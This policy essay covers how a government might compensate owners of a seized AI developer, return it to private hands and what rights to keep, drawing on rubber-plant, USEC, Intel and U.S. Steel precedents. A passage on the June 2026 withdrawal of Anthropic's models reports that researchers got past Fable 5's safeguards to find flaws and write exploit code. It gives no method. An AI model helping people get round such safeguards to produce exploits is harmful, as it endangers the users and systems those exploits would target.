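A court could find market rents for some of what a developer uses, such as computing capacity. Cloud companies often charge a different price for a few months than for a contract of several years. Many developers are long-term tenants of cloud companies, as General Motors was a tenant in Chicago, so they may have to keep paying for capacity the government is using. The 1945 ruling supports their claim to a short-term price. But nobody rents out a whole AI developer, so a court would have to guess what a temporary operator would pay for its researchers, models and customers together.

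The market value of a company's shares can change sharply within weeks, which makes it an unreliable substitute for a valuation. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that they rose 17 percent that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that they fell below $83 within a week. By December 4, according to Fortune, they were about 45 percent above the offering price. These prices imply that the company was worth less than $1.5 trillion in late November and almost $2.2 trillion in early December.

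Averaging prices over a period reduces the effect of any single day. The Treasury used a twenty-day average for its bank warrants, but by December 4 Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days. A developer has no daily share price if it has not sold shares to the public or is a division of a larger company. Rumors of a seizure can also push the price down beforehand. Prices after the seizure are even less useful. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Kimball case, property that the government has taken has no market value except as a claim against the government. Investors would be guessing how much compensation a court would award, and the court would then use their guess to set the amount.

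Part of a model's loss of value during federal control is ordinary wear, which the rent should cover. But under private control, the developer would have trained a successor, and if the government prevented that, the owners would have a claim for unusual damage. To value that claim, appraisers would have to estimate how well a model that was never trained would have sold.

If a contractor's copy of the firm's weights has reached a competitor, returning the weights does not restore their value, and money is the only remedy. The 1945 ruling that destroying property counts as taking it would help the owners, as would *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. The owners would still have to show what the secret was worth before the leak and that the leak came from the government.

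### An invented developer under three methods

Halden is a fictional AI developer with 10 billion shares. Over the six months before the government takes control, the shares sell for an average of $100, which makes the company worth $1 trillion. It had operating losses of $4 billion, $10 billion and $22 billion in the three previous years. The government runs it for 14 months and then returns it to the same shareholders. In those 14 months it loses another $30 billion, almost all of it spent on training one new model, and the Treasury covers the loss.

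At the return, appraisers value Halden at $820 billion. They explain the change as follows:

| Cause | Effect on Halden's value |
|---|---|
| Rivals released better models | −$250 billion |
| Government orders drove away foreign customers and researchers | −$80 billion |
| The new model, trained with public money | +$150 billion |
| Total | −$180 billion |

Halden had an average operating loss of $12 billion a year over the three years, so a formula based on past earnings, like the standard return, pays the owners nothing. But they avoid the $30 billion loss, which they would have had to cover themselves if the company had been under private control.

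Under the average share price method, the owners receive a yearly return on the company's value before the seizure. At 6 percent of $1 trillion, that is $60 billion a year, or $70 billion for 14 months. The rate matters as much as the price, since each percentage point is worth almost $12 billion over those 14 months. A statute that fixes the method of averaging but not the rate therefore leaves the size of the payment unsettled.

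Under **appraisal at both dates**, the government pays the difference between $1 trillion and $820 billion, or $180 billion. The Kimball family asked for this method, and the Supreme Court rejected it. It suits the owners here because Halden's value fell. If the value had risen to $1.1 trillion, they would have received nothing for the government's 14 months of use.

| Method | Payment to owners | Payment plus value of Halden | Total cost to the Treasury | Who bears the $250 billion fall caused by rivals |
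|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings | Nothing | $820 billion | $30 billion | Owners |
| Average share price | $70 billion | $890 billion | $100 billion | Owners |
| Appraisal at both dates | $180 billion | $1,000 billion | $210 billion | Treasury |

Paying the owners the difference between two appraisals insures them against competition. If rivals would have overtaken Halden anyway, the shareholders would have lost the $250 billion without government action, and taxpayers have little reason to cover that loss. Under the other two methods, the owners bear the whole fall in value, including the $80 billion the government caused.

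The new model raises the opposite problem. Under the first two methods, the owners get a model that adds $150 billion to their company's value, while taxpayers paid the $30 billion to train it. With two appraisals, the whole $150 billion reduces what the Treasury owes, even though the model also drew on Halden's existing research and staff. Much of what looks like an operating loss at an AI developer is investment, so the dispute in the Pewee case affects who pays for the model. If the government must bear all losses during control, as Black argued, it pays for a model that the owners keep. Under Reed's rule, the owners would bear the cost unless the government had ordered training that the company would not otherwise have done.

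Settling each item separately gives a fairer result. The government could pay the owners $70 billion in rent and $80 billion for the damage it caused, and charge them the $30 billion cost of the model. The owners would receive a net $120 billion, giving them $940 billion including the returned company. They would still bear the loss in value caused by rivals, and they would keep the model's value above its cost. The Treasury's total cost would be $150 billion. A statute could instead let the public share the gain from the model, but appraisers would then have to value the model separately.

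All these figures depend on appraisals that could easily be wrong. An appraisal 10 percent too low at the return would value Halden at $738 billion and raise the payment under the two-appraisal method from $180 billion to $262 billion. The causes of a loss in value are even harder to separate. Rivals may have overtaken Halden because its best researchers left, and the researchers may have left because of government orders. Whoever has to prove the cause will probably lose much of the disputed amount. The Kimball ruling put that burden on the owner, but the government would hold most of the evidence during control. An independent valuation on the first day, with a list of models, contracts, staff and computing capacity, would help both sides, much as a survey of the track would have helped in 1917.

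If the government had instead bought Halden at its average share price, the Treasury would have paid $1 trillion at the start and borne every later change in value. It would then have to sell a company worth $820 billion. Anthropic's offering, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion, so the Treasury would probably need many sales over several years. If it priced each sale so that buyers gained 10 percent on the first day, it would give up about $75 billion in total, more than the rent it would have owed for 14 months of temporary control.

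## Choosing which rights the government keeps

When the government returns a company to private hands, it can regulate the company like any other business or keep a special right over it. If it keeps a special right, buyers will pay less because they cannot fully control the company, and a former owner may have a claim for the difference between what the government took and what it returned.

| Right | What it protects | Effect on the firm's value | How it ends |
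|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation only | Whatever the law protects across the industry | Small, since rivals bear the same costs | Congress or the regulator changes the rule |
| Covenant for a fixed term | One kind of conduct, such as keeping a plant ready | Lower by the cost of compliance | On its date |
| Cap on who may own the firm | Its independence or nationality | Lower, since some likely buyers cannot bid | On its date, or never |
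| Passive shareholding | The public's share of later gains | Lower for other owners if the government underpays | When the government sells |
| Golden share | The decisions on the veto list | Lower by an amount that is hard to estimate | Often never |
| Right to take the business back | Supply in an emergency | Lower, depending mainly on the compensation | On its date, or never |

Ordinary regulation is the weakest right the government can keep, but only because it gives the government no special claim on the returned company. It can still be demanding, as it was for the railroads after 1920.

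How long a right lasts affects the company's sale price as much as what the right covers. Suppose a covenant requires a steelmaker to keep open a mill that loses $100 million a year. If buyers discount future money at 8 percent a year, a five-year covenant lowers the company's value by about $400 million, and a permanent one lowers it by $1.25 billion.

### The rubber plants and their ten-year covenant

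During the Second World War, the government built synthetic rubber plants to replace lost imports of natural rubber, and hired tire, oil and chemical companies to run them. By Time magazine's count there were 27 plants, which had cost $500 million and had a book value of $160 million when the government sold them in 1955.

The US government had tried to sell its synthetic rubber plants since 1946 but found too few buyers. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, reports that chemical companies did buy four of the five plants making styrene, a rubber ingredient, in those years. The government kept the right to buy a fixed proportion of their output. Such a right protects supply without giving officials any say in how the owner runs the plant.

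In August 1953, Congress set the terms for selling the government's remaining rubber plants. Under the act, printed in the United States Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014), a temporary commission had to take proposals for at least six months and then negotiate for at least seven months. Its members and negotiators could not work for a buyer until two years after they left.

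The commission had to obtain "full fair value" for each plant. It started from the highest genuine bid from anyone competent to run the plant, and could recommend a lower one if it explained to Congress why. The sales also had to create a competitive industry in which small businesses could buy a fair share of the rubber at fair prices. The Attorney General had up to ninety days to advise whether the plan would violate the antitrust laws.

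Congress then had sixty days to review the contracts, and either house alone could block any of them. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against congressional vetoes would prohibit that procedure today. The plants on offer had to be able to make at least 500,000 long tons of general-purpose rubber a year and 43,000 of butyl, the kind used in inner tubes. If vetoes or withdrawals left less than that, the United States Code barred the sale of any plant, so the country could not end up with a private industry too small to supply it.

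The commission received 56 proposals from 35 prospective buyers and recommended sales well above both minimums. The plants it sold all went to the highest bidders, at about 99 percent of their estimated replacement cost after depreciation. It turned down the only bid for one plant because it could not negotiate a fair price.

Solo doubted the competition test had much effect. Every plant that made finished general-purpose rubber drew a single bid, from the company already running it, except one in Los Angeles that a Shell subsidiary also bid on. Only Standard Oil and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. He thought the bidders might have had an agreement but offered no direct evidence of one. With so few rival bids, nobody could be sure the highest was a fair price.

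Every sale contract also had a ten-year national security clause, which required the buyer to have the plant, or equal capacity, making rubber within 180 days of a government request. But the buyer could get an indefinite extension if it could not get the labor or materials. Solo pointed out that both would be scarce in an emergency, when the government would need the rubber.

The clause probably had little effect on the price because it required so little. The commission relied more on growing commercial demand for synthetic rubber to keep the plants running, and Solo thought the commission was probably right. A stronger covenant could have required the owner to keep spare parts and trained workers ready, but buyers would have deducted that cost from their bids.

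### USEC's ownership limits

The United States Enrichment Corporation, or USEC, enriched uranium for nuclear power plants. Congress created it in 1992 as a government corporation to take over two Energy Department plants, in Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio. In July 1998 the government sold the whole company in a public offering at $14.25 a share. It received about $1.9 billion, part of which the company had borrowed.

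As with Conrail, nobody could hold more than 10 percent of the votes for the first three years. Another rule, with no end date, barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing the company if foreigners owned, controlled or dominated it. This protected a sensitive technology, but it also kept out foreign enrichment companies, which knew the business best and might have paid the most.

The ownership limits did not address a conflict within USEC's business. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over twenty years, after Russia diluted it into reactor fuel. USEC was the government's agent for these purchases. Each shipment helped keep bomb material away from thieves and hostile governments, but it also competed with the output of USEC's own plants.

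Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had opposed the sale because a private owner would have a reason to resist Russian imports. In 1999, when market prices had fallen below what USEC was paying Russia, the company asked the government for about $200 million and said it might resign as agent. The government refused the money, and USEC stayed on as agent. For a time, an important nonproliferation program depended on whether a private company found it worthwhile, though the agreement survived and deliveries finished in 2013.

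USEC had also promised the Treasury to run both plants until 2005. The promise had exceptions, including one that applied if the company's credit rating fell below investment grade. That happened in early 2000, and USEC stopped enriching uranium at the Portsmouth plant the next year. An exception like this protects a weak company from ruin, but it also releases the company from its promise when it is most likely to close a plant.

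The government had barred foreigners from controlling USEC, but that rule could not prevent the company from failing. USEC ended enrichment at Paducah in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Its plants used an old process that consumed a great deal of electricity, demand had fallen after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it had not found the money to finish a modern plant. Federal ownership might not have prevented these problems, though the government could have paid for the new plant itself. By the time of the bankruptcy, the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European company.

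### Intel and the passive shareholding

A government that wants a share of later gains can keep some stock. Solo suggested this for the rubber industry, using Canada as his model. The Canadian government had put its wartime rubber plants into a company called Polymer, which a largely independent board ran for profit. A government could sell such a company's shares gradually and keep some to retain a say in national security matters.

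The largest recent example, the chipmaker Intel, had not been under federal control. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9 percent of the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government would pay $8.87 billion in return, or about $20.47 a share, most of it grant money already awarded to Intel. The department also released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from most of its obligations under the grant, so the government gave up conditions on how Intel used the money and received stock instead.

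The terms were these:

| Term | Shares | Warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 274.6 million at first, and 158.7 million held in escrow until Intel receives the rest of the money | 240.5 million |
| Price | $20.74 and $20.00 a share | $20.00 a share |
| Condition | None for the first group | Usable only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent |
| Sale by the government | Not for one year, then only in broad offerings | The same |
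| End date | None | Five years after closing |

The department must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on matters that would harm Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement. This keeps officials out of ordinary decisions, but it also gives existing management a large block of votes that other shareholders would have to overcome to replace the board.

The warrants work like a covenant that the government can enforce without suing. If Intel gives up control of its factories, the government can buy new shares at $20 each, leaving the other shareholders with a smaller share of the company. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) valued the government's shares at about $36 billion in April, which works out to $83 each. At that price, the warrants would be worth roughly $15 billion if Intel triggered them.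 The penalty's size now depends on Intel's share price and may have little to do with the harm to national security.

The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* noted that the government had not set out a plan to sell its stake. In August 2026 Intel prepared to sell $15 billion of new stock, later increased to $20 billion. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beforehand, and Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The Commerce Department decided not to buy any of the new stock, so the offering would reduce its percentage of the company. Intel's summary of the 2025 agreement lists no government veto over new shares. Tan may only have been informing his largest investor, but Intel depends on Commerce for export licenses and subsidies, so it has reason to want the department's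 approval even without a veto.

The ban on selling the shares ended that same month. Jeong (2026) still described the government as an Intel shareholder in a November 25 article for the Korean news site iNews24.

### The U.S. Steel golden share

In June 2025 President Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel on condition that he receive a golden share. It is a single preferred share that cannot be sold and pays nothing, according to the law firm Cravath. Without the consent of the President or a person he chooses, U.S. Steel may not:

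- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad;
- reduce the investment that Nippon promised;
- close certain plants before specified dates;
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business.

The last three restrictions appear in the company's charter, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* and the law firm Weil. The full national security agreement behind the charter is not public. The government can also appoint a director.

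The charter gives the right of consent to Trump by name while he is President. At other times, the right belongs to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, S&P Global reported. A future President would therefore have to exercise the right through those departments.

Nippon wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but officials refused, according to The Daily Upside. Lutnick called the share "perpetual". Some of the vetoes over plant closures expire on set dates, so the share will probably cover fewer decisions over time but never expire.

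Nippon agreed in 2023 to pay $55 for each U.S. Steel share, long before the government asked for a golden share. The price did not change, so Nippon bore the cost of the new restrictions. In a sale by the government, bidders would know the restrictions beforehand and offer less, so taxpayers would bear the cost.

The administration used its new powers within three months of the purchase. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop operations there in November but planned to keep paying them. Fortune (2025) reported that after Lutnick learned of the plan, the administration used the golden share to stop the shutdown. This protected steelmaking in the town, at least for a while, but it also showed investors that officials were willing to overrule the company.

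In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* of November 20, 2025, Trump chose William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, to exercise the vetoes. Trump also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as director. Kimmitt's agency investigates whether foreign steelmakers sell in the United States at unfairly low prices, so he helps run trade cases that can benefit U.S. Steel while also deciding whether the company may close a mill.

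A veto also makes its holder answerable for the decisions he allows. Noah wrote in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (September 2026) that the golden share put Trump in a bind. A President who can block a mill's closure has a political reason to do so before an election, even if the mill has no future. The share was still in force that autumn.

### A right to take the business back

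Congress kept the government's right to take back rubber plants that it leased out, but not those it sold. The commission could lease out the plants that used alcohol to make butadiene, a rubber ingredient. These leases ran for one to three years and had a *recapture clause*, which let the government end the lease and take back the plant if the President decided that the national interest required it. In 1956 Congress required the same clause in leases of up to fifteen years for some chemical equipment in Baltimore.

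In *Executive Order 10678*, Eisenhower (1956) had the Secretary of Defense determine the military needs that governed both the recapture clauses and the ten-year covenants. This gave the decision to the department that would know whether it needed rubber, rather than the agency that collected the rent.

Recapture is simpler under a lease because the government still owns the property. A tenant who may lose a plant at any time will pay less rent and invest less in it, but a short lease limits the loss. A buyer expects to keep the plant for decades, and would want either a large discount or a firm promise of compensation before accepting a recapture clause.

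### Rights over an AI developer

After returning an AI developer to private hands, the government could keep a copy of the developer's model weights, a license to use models built under federal control, access for safety testing, limits on foreign owners, and the power to resume control.

#### A kept copy of the weights

If the government returns a developer's model weights but keeps a copy, the developer can use its main asset again but cannot decide who else uses it. Most of the weights' value lies in that power to exclude others, which the developer lacks if an agency can run the model, train a new one from it or pass it to a contractor.

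Suppose a returned model would earn $30 billion a year for two years, including $3 billion a year from federal agencies. If the agencies use their own copy instead of paying, the owner loses $6 billion. A 5 percent chance that the copy leaks on the first day and halves the other $54 billion of revenue would add an expected loss of about $1.4 billion. In this example, a rule that let the government store the weights but not use them would remove most of the owner's loss, because free government use costs the owner more than the risk of a leak.

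The usual reply is that the government needs to keep a copy of the model for national security. Agencies may have built the model into military systems during federal control and may need a year or more to replace it. The company might later fail or refuse to serve the government. Investigators might need the exact model to understand an accident or attack. Intelligence agencies may not want the developer to see what they ask the model, so they need to run it on their own computers.

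Most of these needs justify something narrower than a permanent copy for general use. A temporary license can cover the systems already in service. An independent custodian can hold the weights in escrow and release them only if the company fails or breaks its contract. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes escrow for "essential model infrastructure" at firms that public money has supported. A sealed archive would be enough for investigators, who do not need to run the model every day.

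The best argument for letting the government keep a working copy of the model is secrecy, because neither escrow nor a service contract would hide its questions from the developer. That justifies holding the weights, but the government can do so under a paid license with an end date. The end date would matter little if the model became outdated within two years anyway. Every extra copy also gives thieves another target, so officials who want one for security reasons have to show that its benefits outweigh that risk.

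#### A license to models built under control

If the government pays to train a new model during federal control, it has a better claim to keep using that model. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the government usually gets a free, nonexclusive license to inventions that contractors make with federal research money. The contractor can still sell the invention to everyone else. A similar license would let agencies use the publicly funded model without taking the owner's commercial customers, as long as their contractors could use it only for government work.

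The new model would also contain older private property, such as the developer's training methods and licensed data. The government neglected this problem in its rubber plants, letting the companies that ran them build their own patented processes into the machinery. In 1954, several of these companies told prospective buyers that they would enforce their patent rights. Standard Oil alone listed 163 patents on butyl rubber. Phillips Petroleum intended to charge private owners a royalty for continuing to run plants as the government had.

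The commission circulated these claims without judging them, so a bidder could not know how much it would have to pay a rival. Solo thought that this uncertainty helped explain the shortage of bids, and that the government could have settled the claims during the more than ten years it owned the plants. For an AI developer, the natural time to settle who owns what is before each training run, when the government controls the money and the engineers remember which methods they brought.

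#### Safety testing and foreign owners

Giving the government access to models for safety testing takes little from the owner, because testers can work on the developer's own computers and don't need a copy of the model. If only the returned company had to give access, its rivals could release models sooner. A general law covering all developers would avoid this, and the government would have no special right over the company that had to be ended later.

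The government may not need ownership to delay a release. *The Shareholder's Brake*, published in the newsletter scenarica, reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to slow the release of GPT-5.6, and that the company first gave the model to about twenty partners. But this was only a request, and a developer in a weaker position or under more pressure from investors might refuse.

A limit on foreign ownership would keep a hostile state from buying an AI developer returned to private hands. It would also shrink the pool of buyers for a very large company, since Gulf governments are among the biggest investors in AI. A ban on foreign control alone would lower the sale price less than a ban on all foreign shareholders, because foreign funds could still buy small stakes. Neither ban would stop foreigners from stealing the model's weights or renting the model through a cloud service.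 USEC's history suggests pairing such a limit with a plan for the company's survival.

#### Power to resume control

The government might want the company back in a new emergency. The steel decision of 1952 shows that a President cannot count on having the power to retake it without a statute. Congress could pass a general law for such emergencies or reserve a right to retake only this company.

Investors would consider both the chance of a second seizure and the likely compensation. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. If investors see a 5 percent chance each year that the government will seize it again, and expect to be paid 80 percent of its value if that happens, their expected loss is $10 billion a year. A law guaranteeing full payment would remove most of that loss, even if the chance of seizure stayed the same.

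A loosely defined power to retake the company would also lead managers to ask for officials' approval in advance, much as Tan called Lutnick, because they would know that a vague finding could be enough to trigger it. The government would then keep a good deal of control without using the power. To prevent this, the law could require a specific event, such as the theft of the company's most capable model, and a new public finding that lesser measures would not work before officials could act.

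### When the regulator also profits

A government that owns part of an AI developer gains when the developer's value rises, and safety rules can lower that value. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If regulators delayed a new model for six months and the company's value fell by 10 percent, the public would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. Scenarica argues that anyone responsible for earning the public a return would have a duty to point out that cost whenever regulators considered a delay.

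This conflict is sharper than in most earlier cases. Bank regulators and shareholders both usually want a bank to stay solvent, but an AI regulator may have to hold back a product that would make a lot of money.

The danger of keeping a stake comes less from the sum of money than from giving someone in the government the job of increasing it. The government already taxes profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger financial interest in every profitable company than a 5 percent stake would, and $4 billion is a tiny part of the federal budget. But unlike the tax revenue from one company, a stake has a daily price, and an official's reputation can depend on it.

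When the government owns shares in a company, regulators may go easy on it or be harder on its rivals. According to Jeong, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has also raised the risk that officials may use the shares to pursue public aims at the expense of the other owners. The same article cites a Reuters analysis of the government's deal that lets Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China if they pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. Officials who are supposed to restrict those exports for security reasons now bring in more money by approving them.

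The Intel agreement contains a smaller conflict of this kind. If Intel has not received all the escrow money by the end of the program, for whatever reason, the government still receives half of the remaining escrowed shares. If $1 billion went unpaid, the government would keep that money and receive 25 million shares.

It is hard to prove that government ownership changed a regulator's decision. In 2010, while the Treasury owned most of General Motors, federal safety officials decided not to investigate reports of failed airbags in the Chevrolet Cobalt. The company began recalling those cars for a deadly ignition defect in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The same agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the rescue, so ownership is an unlikely explanation. Even so, when the government owns a company, its regulators have to answer the suspicion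 that ownership influenced them.

Kalash would put any public stake in a fund separate from the departments that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and the company would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law. The Intel stake does not meet the first condition, because the Commerce Department holds the shares and also administers chip subsidies and export controls.

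A separate fund would help, but its managers and the safety regulators might still answer to the same President. A short deadline for selling the shares would limit the conflict more reliably. The government could also take its share of the gains through a tax on the whole industry, which would give it no reason to favor one developer over another.

### Four tests for a retained right

A drafter can test each proposed right by asking what it is for, when it ends, who can waive it and which court can enforce it.

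The purpose has to be narrow enough for an outsider to tell when the government has achieved it. "National security" would justify keeping the weights forever, while "to run the Navy's supply system until a replacement is in service" limits both how the government can use the weights and how long it can keep them. The narrower purpose also shows which powers are unnecessary, since the Navy would not need a veto over the location of the developer's headquarters.

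Each right's end date should depend on what the right protects. A license for one model might last eighteen months, while a limit on foreign control could reasonably last ten years. If officials can extend a right, they should have to make a new finding to do so, and the right should lapse if they don't.

Someone must be able to waive the right early, since a mill may become impossible to save or a foreign investor may be the only one willing to rescue the company. But an official who can waive it privately can also trade the waiver for a favor. At U.S. Steel, one person's written consent is enough. A small independent board that published its reasons would be slower, but a company could not get a waiver just by persuading one official in private.

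Finally, the government must be able to enforce the right, and the company must be able to enforce the limits on that right. Intel warned investors that enforcing an agreement against the government is "inherently uncertain". A company can usually sue the United States for money when it breaks a contract, but can rarely get an order making the government perform. Money would be a poor remedy if an agency kept using weights it had promised to delete. A statute would have to give a named court the power to order the deletion and appoint an inspector to confirm that neither the agency nor its contractors kept a copy.

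## Putting exit terms into an AI statute

Four American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the public a stake in AI developers or prepare the government to take them over. None includes terms for later giving up that stake or control.

### What the proposals leave out

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the most complete. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, leaving its existing owners with half the company. A seven-member commission, chosen by the President from lists made by congressional leaders, would vote the Treasury's shares and fill as many board seats as it could. The directors it picked could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit,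 and nobody could sue them for it.

The bill has no end date, no procedure for a sale and no right for a company to buy back its shares. It also keeps the government's percentage from shrinking when a company sells new stock, whereas the government's percentage of Intel was due to shrink in that case. For every new share issued to an investor or employee, the company would have to issue another to the government.

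The commission might still be able to sell shares as part of managing the fund, since the bill does not forbid it, and it might have to sell them to fund payments to the public. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent annual dividend, or $350 billion, could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. But companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The bill provides that payments to the public shall not require a sale of shares, but it names no other source of cash on that scale. Congress would have to accept much smaller payments or let the commission sell shares with no rules on price or buyers.

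Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. President Trump described his own idea to reporters in June 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed how much of the companies it wanted or how it would use the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children. The choice affects the exit because a fund can hold shares forever, while assets put into a child's account eventually belong to a private person.

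Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025. It would set up an Energy Department program to test the largest models. The program would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields. It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill has no terms for ending a nationalization. Developers would have to hand over their model weights on request, and the bill has no rule for deleting them when the program closes. Two short amendments could fix both omissions.

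In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a plan that would apply only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets. The government would then turn their research into public laboratories with pay in line with the civil service, while local or regional utilities ran the computing. The essay does not discuss returning the laboratories to private hands later, but its argument suggests this would be difficult. If models lose their value within months, as Schneier and Sanders write, a laboratory's lasting assets are its staff and its computing capacity. Under their plan, the best-paid staff might have left by then, and the computing would belong to someone else.

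### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was a public version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model with strong hacking abilities, and had safeguards meant to block those abilities. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

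Three days later, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

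*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, traces the order to Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown considered both uses novel, partly because the department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export.

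The restriction ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and a Commerce Department testing center had checked the new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1, with limits on use for the first week.

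No published legal standard determined when the restriction had to end. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion, so officials did reconsider the issue in the regulation, but he did not specify how low the risk had to be. He also kept the power to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane noted that Anthropic would have no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if he reimposed it.

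The better safeguards may have persuaded him, but there were other pressures to lift the restriction. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, argued that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but called the politics of the reversal hazy. Without written reasons, the next developer cannot tell which of these factors it would need to win a release.

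The courts had little time to help. A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge on June 23 to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later. An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can rule on it. In a separate dispute over the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a judge was able to examine the government's reasons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states, "The record is slim." A statute that requires written findings on the day of the action gives a court something to review and makes it harder for officials to come up with reasons afterward.

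Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau responsible for the order, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

The administration then wrote a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models before release. It had not published the framework by October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that developers in practice needed permission to release a leading model. Trump's June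 executive order expressly disclaims any such requirement, and an analysis on the legal site Just Security argued that courts would block a mandatory scheme that had no basis in statute.

The June order fell short of federal control, but it matters for a statute on ending such control because officials could use the same kind of letter after returning a company to private hands. Anthropic's promises also work like a covenant with no public end date, and nobody outside the agreement can read them in full.

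### Whether control should end at all

Some people would object to any exit clause because they think AI is too dangerous or too valuable for private owners. The argument from danger is serious because a war or a strike ends, while the danger from AI may grow as models improve. If the government took over a developer because competition was pushing it to release unsafe models, returning it would put the same owners back under the same pressure. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team welcomed that bill as a step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks. A legislator who expects risks on that scale has little reason to promise the owners a return date.

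Both sides can cite nuclear technology as a precedent. In 1946 Congress made the government the only owner of fissionable material. It allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954 and the fuel in 1964, but never nuclear weapons. Congress could divide the technology that way because fuel and weapons are separate objects, whereas a single AI model can both write advertisements and attack software. Anthropic tried to separate the two uses by selling Fable 5 with safeguards and restricting Mythos 5, but the Amazon researchers found a way around the division within days.

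Senator Sanders bases his case more on wealth and democratic control. He argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and be able to slow the technology down. "The public has got to have a significant seat at the table," he told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Newsday. A government that sells its shares also gives up later gains, as the federal government did with Conrail. But the public could share the wealth without control, through a tax or nonvoting stock. The case for permanent control therefore depends on whether the government would make better decisions than private owners.

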